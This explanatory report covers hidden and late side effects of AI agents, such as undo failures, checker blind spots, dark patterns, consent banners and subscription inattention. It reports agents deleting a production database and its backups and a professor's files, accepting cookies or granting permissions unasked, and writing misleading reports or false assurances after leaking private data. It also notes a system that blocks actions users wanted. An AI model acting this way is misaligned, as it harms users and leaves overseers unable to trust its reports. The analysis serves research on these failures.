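- A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. It then tries to remove the agent's changes and keep everyone else's.

They repeated each test with four versions of the text, which differed in character set and line endings.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole-file rollback | Guarded rollback | Three-way merge |
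|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the original (4 of 4) | Restored the original (4 of 4) | Restored the original (4 of 4) |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased that person's work (4 of 4) | Stopped and kept the work (4 of 4) | Removed the agent's edit and kept the work (4 of 4) |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased that person's work (4 of 4) | Stopped and kept the work (4 of 4) | Stopped and kept the work (4 of 4) |

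The whole-file rollback erased the other person's work in all eight tests where there was any. It also succeeded in all eight if success only means returning the file to exactly how it was before the agent touched it. Garcia-Molina and Salem use their flight example to warn against the same mistake.

A little notation shows where the formula for a reversible action falls short. Let $s$ be the original file, $a$ the agent's edit and $b$ the later edit by a colleague, so the current file is $b(a(s))$. Restoring the snapshot gives $s$, but the colleague wants $b(s)$. Applying the inverse of the agent's edit produces this result when

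$$a^{-1}(b(a(s))) = b(a^{-1}(a(s))) = b(s)$$

The first equality holds only if applying $a^{-1}$ and $b$ in either order gives the same result. Edits to separate paragraphs usually meet this condition, but edits to the same line usually don't. Zhai and colleagues' definition applies the inverse immediately after the action, so it doesn't cover cases where something else happens between the two.

Tests with SQLite, a small database program, gave similar results. After the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. Deleting one type of table left behind an empty internal table, so the result was an acceptable equivalent of the original state rather than an exact restoration. When the agent changed a value, SQLite's ROLLBACK command had nothing to undo because the change was already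 permanent when the tool returned its answer.

A different method did work for changed values. The researchers saved the old value before the agent changed it, then restored it only if the record still contained what the agent had written. This avoided overwriting any later edits.

In Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, a commit records a set of changes. The registry classifies committing as restorable because a command called a soft reset reverses it. This worked for ordinary commits. When the agent committed during a merge, the soft reset restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to detect that a merge is in progress. In another test, a colleague committed after the agent. Undoing "the last commit" then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

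The most relevant tests for browsing agents concern drafts, because an agent that closes a tab may discard something the user was writing. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into local web forms, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back.

| Type of draft | Reopening the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopening the closed tab in Safari | Opening the address afresh in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
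| Plain text, unsaved | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text in storage that lasts only for the tab's session | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text, saved locally after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text, saved locally after the first edit only | Full draft | First edit only | First edit only |
| Formatted text, unsaved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved plain text in two of the three browsers tested, but it did not restore unsaved formatted text in any of them. Restarting Chromium or Firefox erased any plain-text draft that the page had not saved locally. The researchers controlled Safari differently from the other browsers, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the browsers. They did not test drafts that a website saves on its own server, as many email services do.

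These cases were chosen to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails in everyday use. None of the cases involved two people changing something at the same moment. But a single failure is enough to disprove an unconditional claim, and the Git merge disproved one in the study's own registry. An action therefore isn't necessarily restorable just because an undo command exists. The undo also has to work in the actual situation and preserve whatever other people have done since. For a task that matters, the simplest way to check is to try the undo on a copy before the agent acts on the original.

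### When the backup is missing

In most of their recovery tests, the researchers made sure a saved copy existed, but in practice people often assume there is one. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) describes how the broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. TV4 investigated and attributed the deletion to human error, with no AI involved, although a newspaper had reported that the production company let an AI agent into its server.

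The case still shows that a deletion's class can depend on whether a backup works. With a working backup, the edit would have been restorable. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so the season had to be re-edited and its launch moved into 2027. Since a new edit is an acceptable substitute for the old one, the loss is compensable if someone can put a limit on the cost, and hard to recover from otherwise. The broadcaster learned the true class only when it needed the backup.

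PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database to a coding agent. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and all its volume-level backups with a single call. The outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the blog of PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, shows the command, which was a short request to delete a storage volume, sent with an access token.

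Railway's early replies suggested that it could not recover the database or any backup. Within days, however, it had restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported. Railway also said that it keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion was hard for PocketOS to recover from because it needed another company to restore the data, and the founder had good reason to believe the deletion was irreversible. Railway announced several changes, including a correction to its interface, where backups had looked unavailable.

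The class also depended on how the request reached Railway. A person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately and had no undo. Anyone who had tested only the website would have wrongly concluded that the agent's deletions could be undone the same way. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

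Some deletions can be undone. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Recovery was possible because a copy existed outside the agent's reach. At PocketOS, one call could remove both the data and the backups the customer relied on.

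### Can software undo an agent's mistakes automatically?

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It finds more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and describes rollback as "the rarest capability". Two recent systems support recovery, one by looking for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it and the other by restoring saved copies afterwards.

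*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. For each type of task, a person writes down how every tool that changes something relates to other tools. For example, one tool may exactly reverse another, reverse it only under certain conditions, or make up for it with some loss. When the agent proposes an action, the system checks these relations against the current records and works backwards to assemble a candidate sequence of inverse actions.

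Each step in this sequence gets a score $\phi$ from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores $w$, the confidence of the person who wrote the relation. A step that compensates with some loss scores

$$\phi = w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, for example, the score is 0.855. Actions that use something up irreversibly or have an effect outside the system score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. Since only the weakest step counts, ten cancellations with a fee each score the same as one.

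Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small or older models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two with the highest initial scores got worse. Five of the six did worse on shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they affect the outside world, even though customers use returns to make up for mistaken purchases.

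It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse helped. In a separate test on airline tasks, the researchers removed every relation except exact inverses. The airline had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The difference is too small to mean much, but the result suggests that most of the benefit may come from refusing to act. POLAR also never runs the inverse sequence to check that it works, so it would miss an error like the one in the Git registry entry.

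Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore saved copies instead. At each decision, their system records a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context (the text the model has in front of it) and $s_t$ is the state of the files in its working folder. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the context together, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

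Restoring both the agent's context and its files raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 long engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring only the context lowered the rate to 43.9%, worse than with no rewinding, apparently because the context no longer matched the files.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library without altering six deliberately damaged test files. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the files. An agent without rewinding reasonably tried to compensate by recreating them. The new files behaved correctly, but the agent failed the task because their contents differed and the task required exact restoration. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, which restored the original files and kept the completed repairs.

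AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to other running programs. In a shared folder, it might also erase a colleague's later edits, as the whole-file rollback did.

Neither POLAR nor AgentRewind can recall an external effect. POLAR gives such effects a score of 0 and blocks them, which prevents some mistakes but also stops actions that the user wanted. AgentRewind can restore the draft of an email and the agent's context from before it was sent, but the email stays in the recipient's inbox. Unless the agent's note mentions the email, the restored context doesn't show that it was sent, so the agent may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, which addresses this risk by recording irreversible effects and using the record to restrict what the agent retries after a restoration.

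## What hides a side effect from the person checking?

Whether a side effect is hidden depends on where the checker looks as well as on where the evidence lies.

Let $E_t(x)$ be the places that hold evidence of a side effect $x$ at time $t$, and let $C$ be the places that a check covers. A check at time $t$ misses the side effect if

$$E_t(x) \cap C = \varnothing$$

The time of the check matters because evidence can disappear. A checkout page shows a ticked newsletter box until the agent submits the order. After that, the person checking can see it only in a saved screenshot.

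### Where the evidence lies

| Place | Side effects it can show | Who can look there |
|---|---|---|
| Final screen | An extra item in the order, a higher total | The user |
| Earlier screen | A ticked newsletter box, a preselected delivery option | Anyone who has the agent's saved screenshots |
| Confirmation email | A new membership, if the company sends an email about it | The user |
| Account settings page | A saved card, a membership, a mailing preference | The user, after logging in |
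| Database | Any record the company stores, including duplicates | The company, or whoever runs a test system |
| Another party's records | An email address that the shop passed to a marketing company | Usually only that party |

Most people check the final screen and perhaps their email. Three common changes appear in neither, and each needs a different check:

| Change | Check that finds it | Checks that miss it |
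|---|---|---|
| The shop saved the user's card | Opening the payment-methods page in the shop account | The order page, the receipt, the browser's settings |
| A site may send notifications | Opening the site permissions in the browser that the agent used | Every page of the shop account |
| A third-party app may read the user's data | Opening the list of connected apps in the account that holds the data | The order page, the browser's settings |

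The browser may also offer to save the card. If the card is saved there too, deleting one copy leaves the other. A notification permission belongs to a particular browser profile, so if the agent ran in a separate browser on a company's server, the user's everyday browser won't show the permission.

To avoid a long registration form, an agent might sign in to a new app with the user's Google account and approve the app's request to read the calendar. The user may later log out of the app and delete its cookies, but the access grant normally remains until someone removes it in the Google account.

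### Automatic checks that miss extra changes

Programs that check agents can also look in the wrong place. Abrich tested the verifiers (the programs that grade runs) of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow. The method has five steps:

1. Take the benchmark's reference solution, a series of actions that completes the task correctly.
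2. Edit it by hand, either to leave out or alter some of the requested work or to add an unrequested change.
3. Run the edited version from a clean start, using the benchmark's normal actions.
4. Inspect the stored data separately to see whether the edit had the intended effect.
5. Let the benchmark's verifier grade the run.

Abrich adapted this from mutation testing, in which programmers insert faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. The fourth step matters because an edit may be harmless. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last write of the correct run in 48 tasks, and the verifier passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of those, the repeat had added no counted write, so those passes aren't evidence that the verifier made a mistake.

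The other six were confirmed errors. Three were versions of the dinner task described earlier, in which the agent asks coworkers for their share of the bill, and three were versions of a task in which the agent adds songs to a queue. The payment test matched each new request to a coworker by its recipient, so two requests to the same person counted as one, and no test checked the number of requests.

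WorkArena checks for extra changes with a script in the web page that sets a warning flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. The verifier reads this flag and also compares the requested fields with the saved record. However, the flag exists only in the page, so it is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich filled one extra field in each of 36 valid runs and called the verifier once after submission, all 36 passed, even though the extra value was in the database every time.

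Some agent software calls the verifier after every step instead. Abrich tested this with 12 extra fields, and the result depended on the type of field and when the agent filled it:

| Extra field | Filled first | Filled last |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-down menu (4 fields) | Caught in all 4 runs | Caught in all 4 runs |
| Text, or a link to another record (8 fields) | Caught in all 8 runs | Passed in all 8 runs |

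The likely explanation is timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but reports a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks the submit button, and the new page then erases the flag. Abrich inferred this from the pattern of results and did not trace the loss directly. In two runs that continued after the verifier had caught the extra field, the flag survived submission, and Abrich could not explain why.

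Both gaps were easy to repair. For AppWorld, Abrich added a test that requires exactly one new payment request for each coworker who still owes money, and a similar count for the song queue. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the correct runs. For WorkArena, Abrich stored the flag outside the page, and the verifier then rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones. But the AppWorld repair catches only mistakes in the actions it counts. One of 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests had also started playing music, and the repaired tests accepted it too.

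By contrast, neither verifier accepted a run that left requested work undone or wrong. They rejected 252 of the 261 edits meant to produce such a run, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code and cautions that the contrast therefore partly reflects where the audit looked. The counts also don't estimate how often verifiers err in general. The 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields on two types of form, and another 48 scheduled comparisons produced no usable result.

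Agents do make this mistake without any editing. Among AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 repeated the same call. At least six left two identical requests in the database, but all 29 runs failed their tests. The gap could matter more in training, because three published methods reward a model only for passing AppWorld's tests and use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task. A model that sent a duplicate on that task would receive full reward. Abrich trained no model, so it is unknown whether such training would make duplicates more common.

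### A separate search for side effects

Instead of writing a test for every possible extra change, a checker can have a language model read through the run and look for them. Rosset and colleagues include such a pass in their Universal Verifier. A model first turns the task into a list of scoring criteria, without seeing what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and grades the run on the most relevant ones. Finally, the separate pass looks for lasting changes that nobody requested and that the criteria have not already penalised.

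In one example, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part at Amazon and AutoZone. The agent also put the part in a shopping cart. The criteria concerned shipping costs and delivery times, so none would have covered the cart.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with those of people on two sets of runs, all by a small model called Fara-7B:

| Measure | 140 runs, labelled in-house | 106 runs, labelled by an outside firm |
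|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on success or failure | 81% | 88% |
| Cohen's κ (0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Failed runs that the verifier accepted | 1% | 8% |
| Successful runs that the verifier rejected | 32% | 31% |

On the second set, the verifier agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. The annotators also missed failures. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their verdicts, 31 from success to failure.

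These figures cover the whole verifier, not the side-effect pass alone, which has no figures of its own. Most runs fail for reasons other than side effects, so a 1% error rate on failed runs doesn't mean that the pass misses 1% of side effects. On three benchmarks, the verifier's error diagnosis found between 2 and 20 side-effect errors per 1,000 runs. Side effects may have been rare, or the verifier may have overlooked many of them. Abrich describes results from another test, AgentHorizon, that make the second explanation plausible. On 232 runs with harmful side effects, the model that detected the most identified the type of mistake in only 24.1%.

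Selecting screenshots by relevance may also hide a side effect. No criterion for buying a coffee grinder would mention newsletters, so a screenshot of the newsletter box could be scored as irrelevant and left out. A side-effect pass that relied on the selected screenshots would then miss the box. No pass over a recording can find a change that appears in neither the screenshots nor the list of actions.

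### Comparing the stored data

A test system can avoid screenshots and inspect its own data. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, do this in Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace with 507 tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and IT support. When a run ends, the software extracts its effects and applies a set of checks:

$$e = \Delta_x(s_0, s_T, \rho), \qquad V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho)$$

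Here $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the states at the start and end of the run, $\rho$ is the record of the run, and $\Delta_x$ extracts the effects $e$ for task $x$. Each check $c_i$ equals 1 if the run meets its condition and 0 if not, so a single failed check makes the verdict $V$ zero. For a refund, one check might require that the correct order shows the refund, and another that no other customer's records changed.

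Thinkingbox checks far more than the final screen, but its extraction and checks are specific to each task, so an extra change counts only if both cover it. It does not compare everything stored before and after, although that would be practical at this scale because the simulated databases hold only 72 to 231 rows for each business area.

Abrich suggests such a comparison as a replacement for separate tests of each task. It would require the run to make the same changes as a correct one:

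$$\Delta(s_0, s_T) = \Delta(s_0, s_{\text{ref}})$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the state after the correct run, and both sides leave out fields such as timestamps that vary for harmless reasons. The comparison has to count repeated records. If each side were a plain set, two identical payment requests would merge into one, and the duplicate would disappear just as it did in AppWorld's test. The collateral-damage formula in *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a set, so it has the same gap for two writes that match in every recorded field. A full comparison also needs a list of acceptable end states for tasks that an agent can complete correctly in several ways.

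Users can't fully compare a live shopping website before and after an agent's run, because they can't read or copy the shop's database. Even the shop would struggle to identify the agent's changes by comparing two complete copies, because other customers place orders in between and the differences would include their changes too. Some of the evidence is also in the databases of payment companies, advertisers and other firms.

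The user could compare the pages they can read by saving the lists of payment methods, memberships, mailing preferences, browser permissions and connected apps before a task, then checking them again afterwards. These lists rarely change on their own in one evening, so a new entry probably came from the agent. This comparison would have found the saved card, the trial and the newsletter in the grinder order, but it would miss anything on a page the user forgot to include.

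### Boxes that start out ticked

Many hidden changes begin with a choice the website made in advance. A checkout page may pre-tick a newsletter box, save the card unless the buyer opts out, or bundle consent so that one button both places the order and accepts marketing emails. In each case, the agent's action log contains only a click on "Place order", so a reviewer who compares the logged actions with the request will find nothing wrong.

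Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 123 dark patterns, using a browser extension to insert them into the live pages of 55 consumer websites and 313 tasks that would lead an agent past them. In one case, the page had already selected a $99.99-a-year plan, and the agent avoided it only by choosing "No, thanks". The study also tested 29 people, 25 of whom believed the inserted designs were part of the websites.

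Overall, people avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%, but the rate depended heavily on the type of pattern:

| Dark pattern | People avoided | Agents avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A less prominent button for the option the user wants | 100% | 95–100% |
| Wording that shames the user for declining | 85% | 83–97% |
| Confusing wording, such as a double negative | 47% | 34–52% |
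| An option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| A fee or other detail hidden behind a link | 18% | 8–15% |

Agents did well when a page openly pressured them and badly when avoiding the pattern required an extra action. The last row is weaker evidence about side effects because an agent failed by not opening the link, which is careless but doesn't necessarily change anything.

Agents that used only screenshots closed fewer pop-up advertisements, whose close buttons were hard to see, than agents that also read the page's code. But two of the three agents that read the code were much worse at recognising disguised advertisements. In some cases, the software marked out the button for the model but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. A person reviewing the full screenshot could still have found the label.

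The setup may have made OpenAI's agent look worse. The agent often stopped to ask for permission, and an automated reply always gave it, where some users would have refused.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) report a larger difference between agents and people. They tested six agents on 600 artificial tasks and 100 tasks on saved copies of real pages. On the artificial tasks, dark patterns led agents to the unwanted outcome in 59.6% to 78.5% of runs and people in 31.0%. On the real pages, the rates were 55.0% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial tasks, none of the agents chose the unwanted outcomes.

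The studies disagree much less about the patterns that matter most here. In *DECEPTICON*, the closest match to pre-ticked boxes is "sneaking", which adds costs, products or commitments without asking.

| Share caught | Option selected in advance (*SusBench*) | Sneaking (*DECEPTICON*) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Agents | 63.3–86.7% | 50.0–86.2% |

In both studies, these designs caught more than half of people and usually a larger share of agents. *SusBench* had too few tasks of this type to show that agents did worse than people, but none of its five agents did better. So a person watching the checkout might well have missed the same box.

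It is less clear whether an outcome check would expose these failures. In *DECEPTICON*, a run can reach the user's goal and still trigger the pattern, for example by buying the right flowers with an unwanted vase. People reached the goal in 81.0% of the artificial tasks and triggered the pattern in 31.0%. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of their runs did both. For every agent, the two shares add up to less than 100%, so many of the agents' mistakes may have spoiled the task, for instance by leading them to the wrong product. An outcome check would catch those mistakes.

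Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. As one family of models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of runs in which the dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. However, the smallest model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, so it may often have avoided the dark pattern only because it got stuck first. Both studies tested 2025 models, so the rates may be out of date, but the designs are still common.

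In *DECEPTICON*, adding a warning about dark patterns to the agent's instructions lowered the patterns' success by 12% on average, and having a second model point them out lowered it by 28.6%. The warnings worked best against countdown timers and claims about popularity, which are easy to see. They helped less when the agent had to take several extra steps to avoid the pattern.

### Cookie banners and browser permissions

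An agent can make a hidden change during almost any task, even one without a purchase, by responding to a cookie banner. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for consent that an agent gives before the user has had a real chance to notice or intervene. Once the banner is gone, the page looks the same to the user whether the agent accepted or refused.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models, all now old, on three banners. Each banner had a button to accept everything, while refusing required opening a further menu. The table shows how often each model accepted in ten attempts:

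| Banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strip at the bottom that does not block the page | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A window that blocks the page | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| A window with sensational, contradictory claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three models opened the detailed settings menu. All three resisted the obviously manipulative window, but two accepted the plain banner every time, even though they could have ignored it. Only the blatant manipulation seems to have made the models cautious.

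Browser agents also differ in how they handle cookie banners and permission requests. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* describes one agent that accepted all cookies when a banner blocked the page, another that asked the user, and a third that blocked banners before they loaded. One agent automatically granted site permissions such as notifications, while others generally ignored the requests if they could finish the task without answering. Developers disagree about how serious such behaviour is. When told of the flaws described in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), some teams said they saw no cause for concern, while others gave the reports their second-highest priority.

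*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), an international study of web tracking, treats an untouched privacy banner as a refusal in Germany and Spain but as consent in California. If an agent ignores the banner, a Californian user who wanted to refuse still gets tracked, even though the agent changed nothing itself.

Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, recorded the network traffic of agents on popular websites to see what happens after an agent accepts a consent banner. In a test with usable logs from 445 sites, they counted a click on a banner as confirmed consent only if the site's consent setting changed within 15 seconds. They then counted the new third-party script sources that appeared within ten seconds of the click. The agent often accepted, and additional scripts from other companies followed.

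In a larger comparison, agents encountered trackers belonging to 1.5 to 1.7 times as many organisations as simpler automated browsers did at the same addresses. The difference was especially large on pages with consent banners. Consent doesn't account for all of the difference, since the agents also stayed longer and clicked on other things. The agents ran on a small model with instructions to dismiss anything that blocked the page, and accepting is often the quickest way to dismiss a consent banner. A stronger model with instructions to refuse might behave quite differently.

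The evidence of this consent is in several places. A browser cookie records the choice, and a network log, if anyone kept one, lists the companies that loaded scripts. Those companies keep the data they collected in their own records.

### Whether agents mention the changes afterwards

Users often read only the agent's final message, so an honest and complete one could make hidden changes visible. It can't list everything, so it would have to select well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions, apparently all programming work. On average, a report mentioned only 9.4% of its session's actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so most omissions are unavoidable and probably welcome. Reports were about 1.6 percentage points less complete when a developer later had to correct the agent's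 code.

Whether the report includes the harmful action matters more. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined 739 trials in which an agent had damaged a database. In 123 of them, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its turn limit. The reports from the other 616 trials usually mentioned the damage. An automatic check flagged 49 of them for missing or denying it, but the researchers read those 49 and found 23 accurate, which leaves at least 26 misleading reports, or 4.2%.

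The result was much worse when private information leaked through an agent's choices. *AgentTell* tested agents that could reveal a secret through the option they picked on a second site. In one scenario, agents that had read about the user's affiliation chose the option that matched it in 90.3% of sessions, although the user had asked them to withhold it. Of the sessions with a leak, 34.5% ended with a false assurance that the agent had disclosed no personal or account information.

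The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Deleting a table takes an explicit command, which is still in the agent's context when it writes the report. Choosing a category from a menu doesn't look like a disclosure, so the agent's reasoning may not have identified one to report. A newsletter box that was already ticked is closer to the menu case, since the agent took no separate action.

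None of these studies measured whether agents mention ticked boxes, saved cards or browser permissions. A user could ask the agent which options were selected when it submitted the order. If the agent's software had kept the last screenshot before the click, the user could check the answer against it.

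## Which side effects surface late, and can they still be undone by then?

A side effect that nobody sees on the day of the task may surface later as a bill, a phone call or a missing file. Whether the user can still do anything about it depends on both its latency and its detection delay, which is the time from the agent's action until someone notices the effect.

In the coffee-grinder order, the membership trial has a latency of 30 days because the shop's billing schedule sets the first fee for day 30. The detection delay depends on where people look and how often. If the user overlooks the charge until they read a card statement on day 45, the detection delay is 45 days. If they open the membership page on the evening of the order, they find the trial at once, and the detection delay is shorter than the latency.

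### Scheduled, triggered and overlooked effects

People notice side effects late for different reasons:

| Why people notice it late | Example | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| The action scheduled a later consequence | A trial that renews for a fee | Known in advance |
| The consequence waits for a trigger | A saved card that a thief later uses | Unknown, and perhaps endless |
| The consequence surfaced at once, but nobody looked | A second payment request to the same coworker | Seconds or minutes |

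A scheduled effect, such as a trial that renews as a paid subscription, is the easiest to anticipate because the shop normally states the renewal date and price. Someone who finds the trial on day 3 knows how long they have to cancel it.

A triggered effect surfaces when a later event sets it off, so it has no fixed date. The user can remove a saved card or a notification permission at any time before anyone uses it. Removing the card after a thief has used it prevents the next charge but doesn't reverse the first. The deleted downloads are also a triggered effect, because the user may not miss a file until a landlord asks for the lease. If the trash has emptied by then, the user can't recover the file.

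An overlooked effect has close to zero latency, and the delay in discovering it comes entirely from people. The coworker who received two payment requests may have noticed within a minute, but the person who sent the agent finds out only if the coworker mentions it.

### How long people pay for subscriptions they don't want

Automatic renewal is the best-studied late consequence, although the research concerns subscriptions that people started themselves. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses transactions from a large US payment card network to estimate how long people keep paying after they would have cancelled. It covers ten popular but unnamed services in areas including entertainment, home security and newspapers.

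Researchers could not ask subscribers whether they still wanted a service, so they looked at what happened when a payment card expired or was lost. A subscriber who does nothing normally keeps paying, but loses the subscription in the month the card is replaced. This is because the new card usually has a different expiry date and security code, which the subscriber has to give to the service. If people reviewed their subscriptions every month, cancellations would not rise much when the card changed.

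Subscriptions ended at a much higher rate around the time the payment card was replaced. Einav and colleagues followed 635,021 pairs of a card account and a service in which the card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The share of original subscribers remaining fell by an average of 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by 8 points a month for two months around the replacement. The drop appeared in all ten services, though some lost far more subscribers than others.

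After a card was replaced, spending on groceries and petrol, which people don't buy by subscription, returned to its earlier level, so a general move to another card is unlikely. But the researchers could not link different accounts belonging to the same person, so a subscriber who moved only the subscription to a second card would look like one who had cancelled. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months eventually resumed payment, which suggests that some of the lapses were unintended.

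To turn the drop into a length of time, the researchers built a model of inattention. Each subscriber has a net value $v_t$ for the service in month $t$, meaning what the service is worth to them minus its price. It changes gradually:

$$v_t = \rho\, v_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\rho$ determines how much of last month's value carries over, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random change. Each month, the subscriber is attentive with probability $\lambda$ and, if so, cancels unless $v_t$ is above zero. An inattentive subscriber renews regardless of $v_t$. In the model, everyone is attentive in the month after a card replacement. A service with low $\lambda$ should therefore lose few subscribers in ordinary months and many after cards are replaced.

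The average estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.18, so the typical subscriber makes an active decision in fewer than one month in five. In a simulation of ten years of renewals, subscribers who would cancel at some point if they always paid attention paid for 34.0 months on average, almost 21 more than the 13.2 months they would have paid for under full attention.

| Service | Attention per month ($\lambda$) | Average months subscribed | Average months with full attention | Extra revenue from inattention |
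|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.502 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| A | 0.111 | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% |
| B | 0.180 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| I | 0.045 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |
| Average of all ten | 0.18 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% |

The delays in the table, given in months, exclude subscribers who would never cancel, but the revenue figures include them. That is why service I has the longest delay but not the largest gain in revenue.

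The longest of these durations are extrapolations, since the study followed each account for only about two years. The cause is also uncertain. The same data fit a second model, in which subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling too much trouble, and in that model the extra revenue averages 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger factor, but describe the evidence as circumstantial. They cite a 2021 survey by the consultancy West Monroe in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. Inattention is clearly the relevant problem for someone who doesn't know that an agent started a trial, because they don't know there is anything to cancel.

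The delay also varied between consumers. The ratio of actual revenue to revenue under full attention was on average 75% larger for the 1.4% of consumers who had taken a cash advance on their card, which the study uses as a sign of low financial sophistication, than for everyone else.

Agent-started subscriptions differ from those in the study in some ways that could make them easier to notice and others that could make them harder. An unfamiliar name on a statement may stand out more than a familiar one. The study also left out each subscriber's first month of payments, because most services lost many more people after that month than after later ones. Some users would presumably catch an unwanted membership after the first month too.

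People who sign up for a trial themselves can take precautions beforehand. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which fewer people took a newspaper subscription when it would renew automatically. Those readers partly foresaw that they would forget to cancel. A user whose agent accepts the trial doesn't get to make that judgement and has no memory of a renewal date.

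### What the law requires before a renewal

A legal rule can shorten the detection delay by requiring a reminder, or lengthen the undo window by granting a right to cancel or withdraw.

In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to disclose the terms of an automatic renewal clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. It doesn't require a reminder. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before most of it would have taken effect. Some states go further. California requires a notice before a free trial ends, but only for trials longer than 31 days, so the requirement wouldn't cover the grinder's 30-day trial. It is unclear whether a click by a customer's AI agent counts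 as the customer's informed consent, because the 2010 Act wasn't written with such agents in mind.

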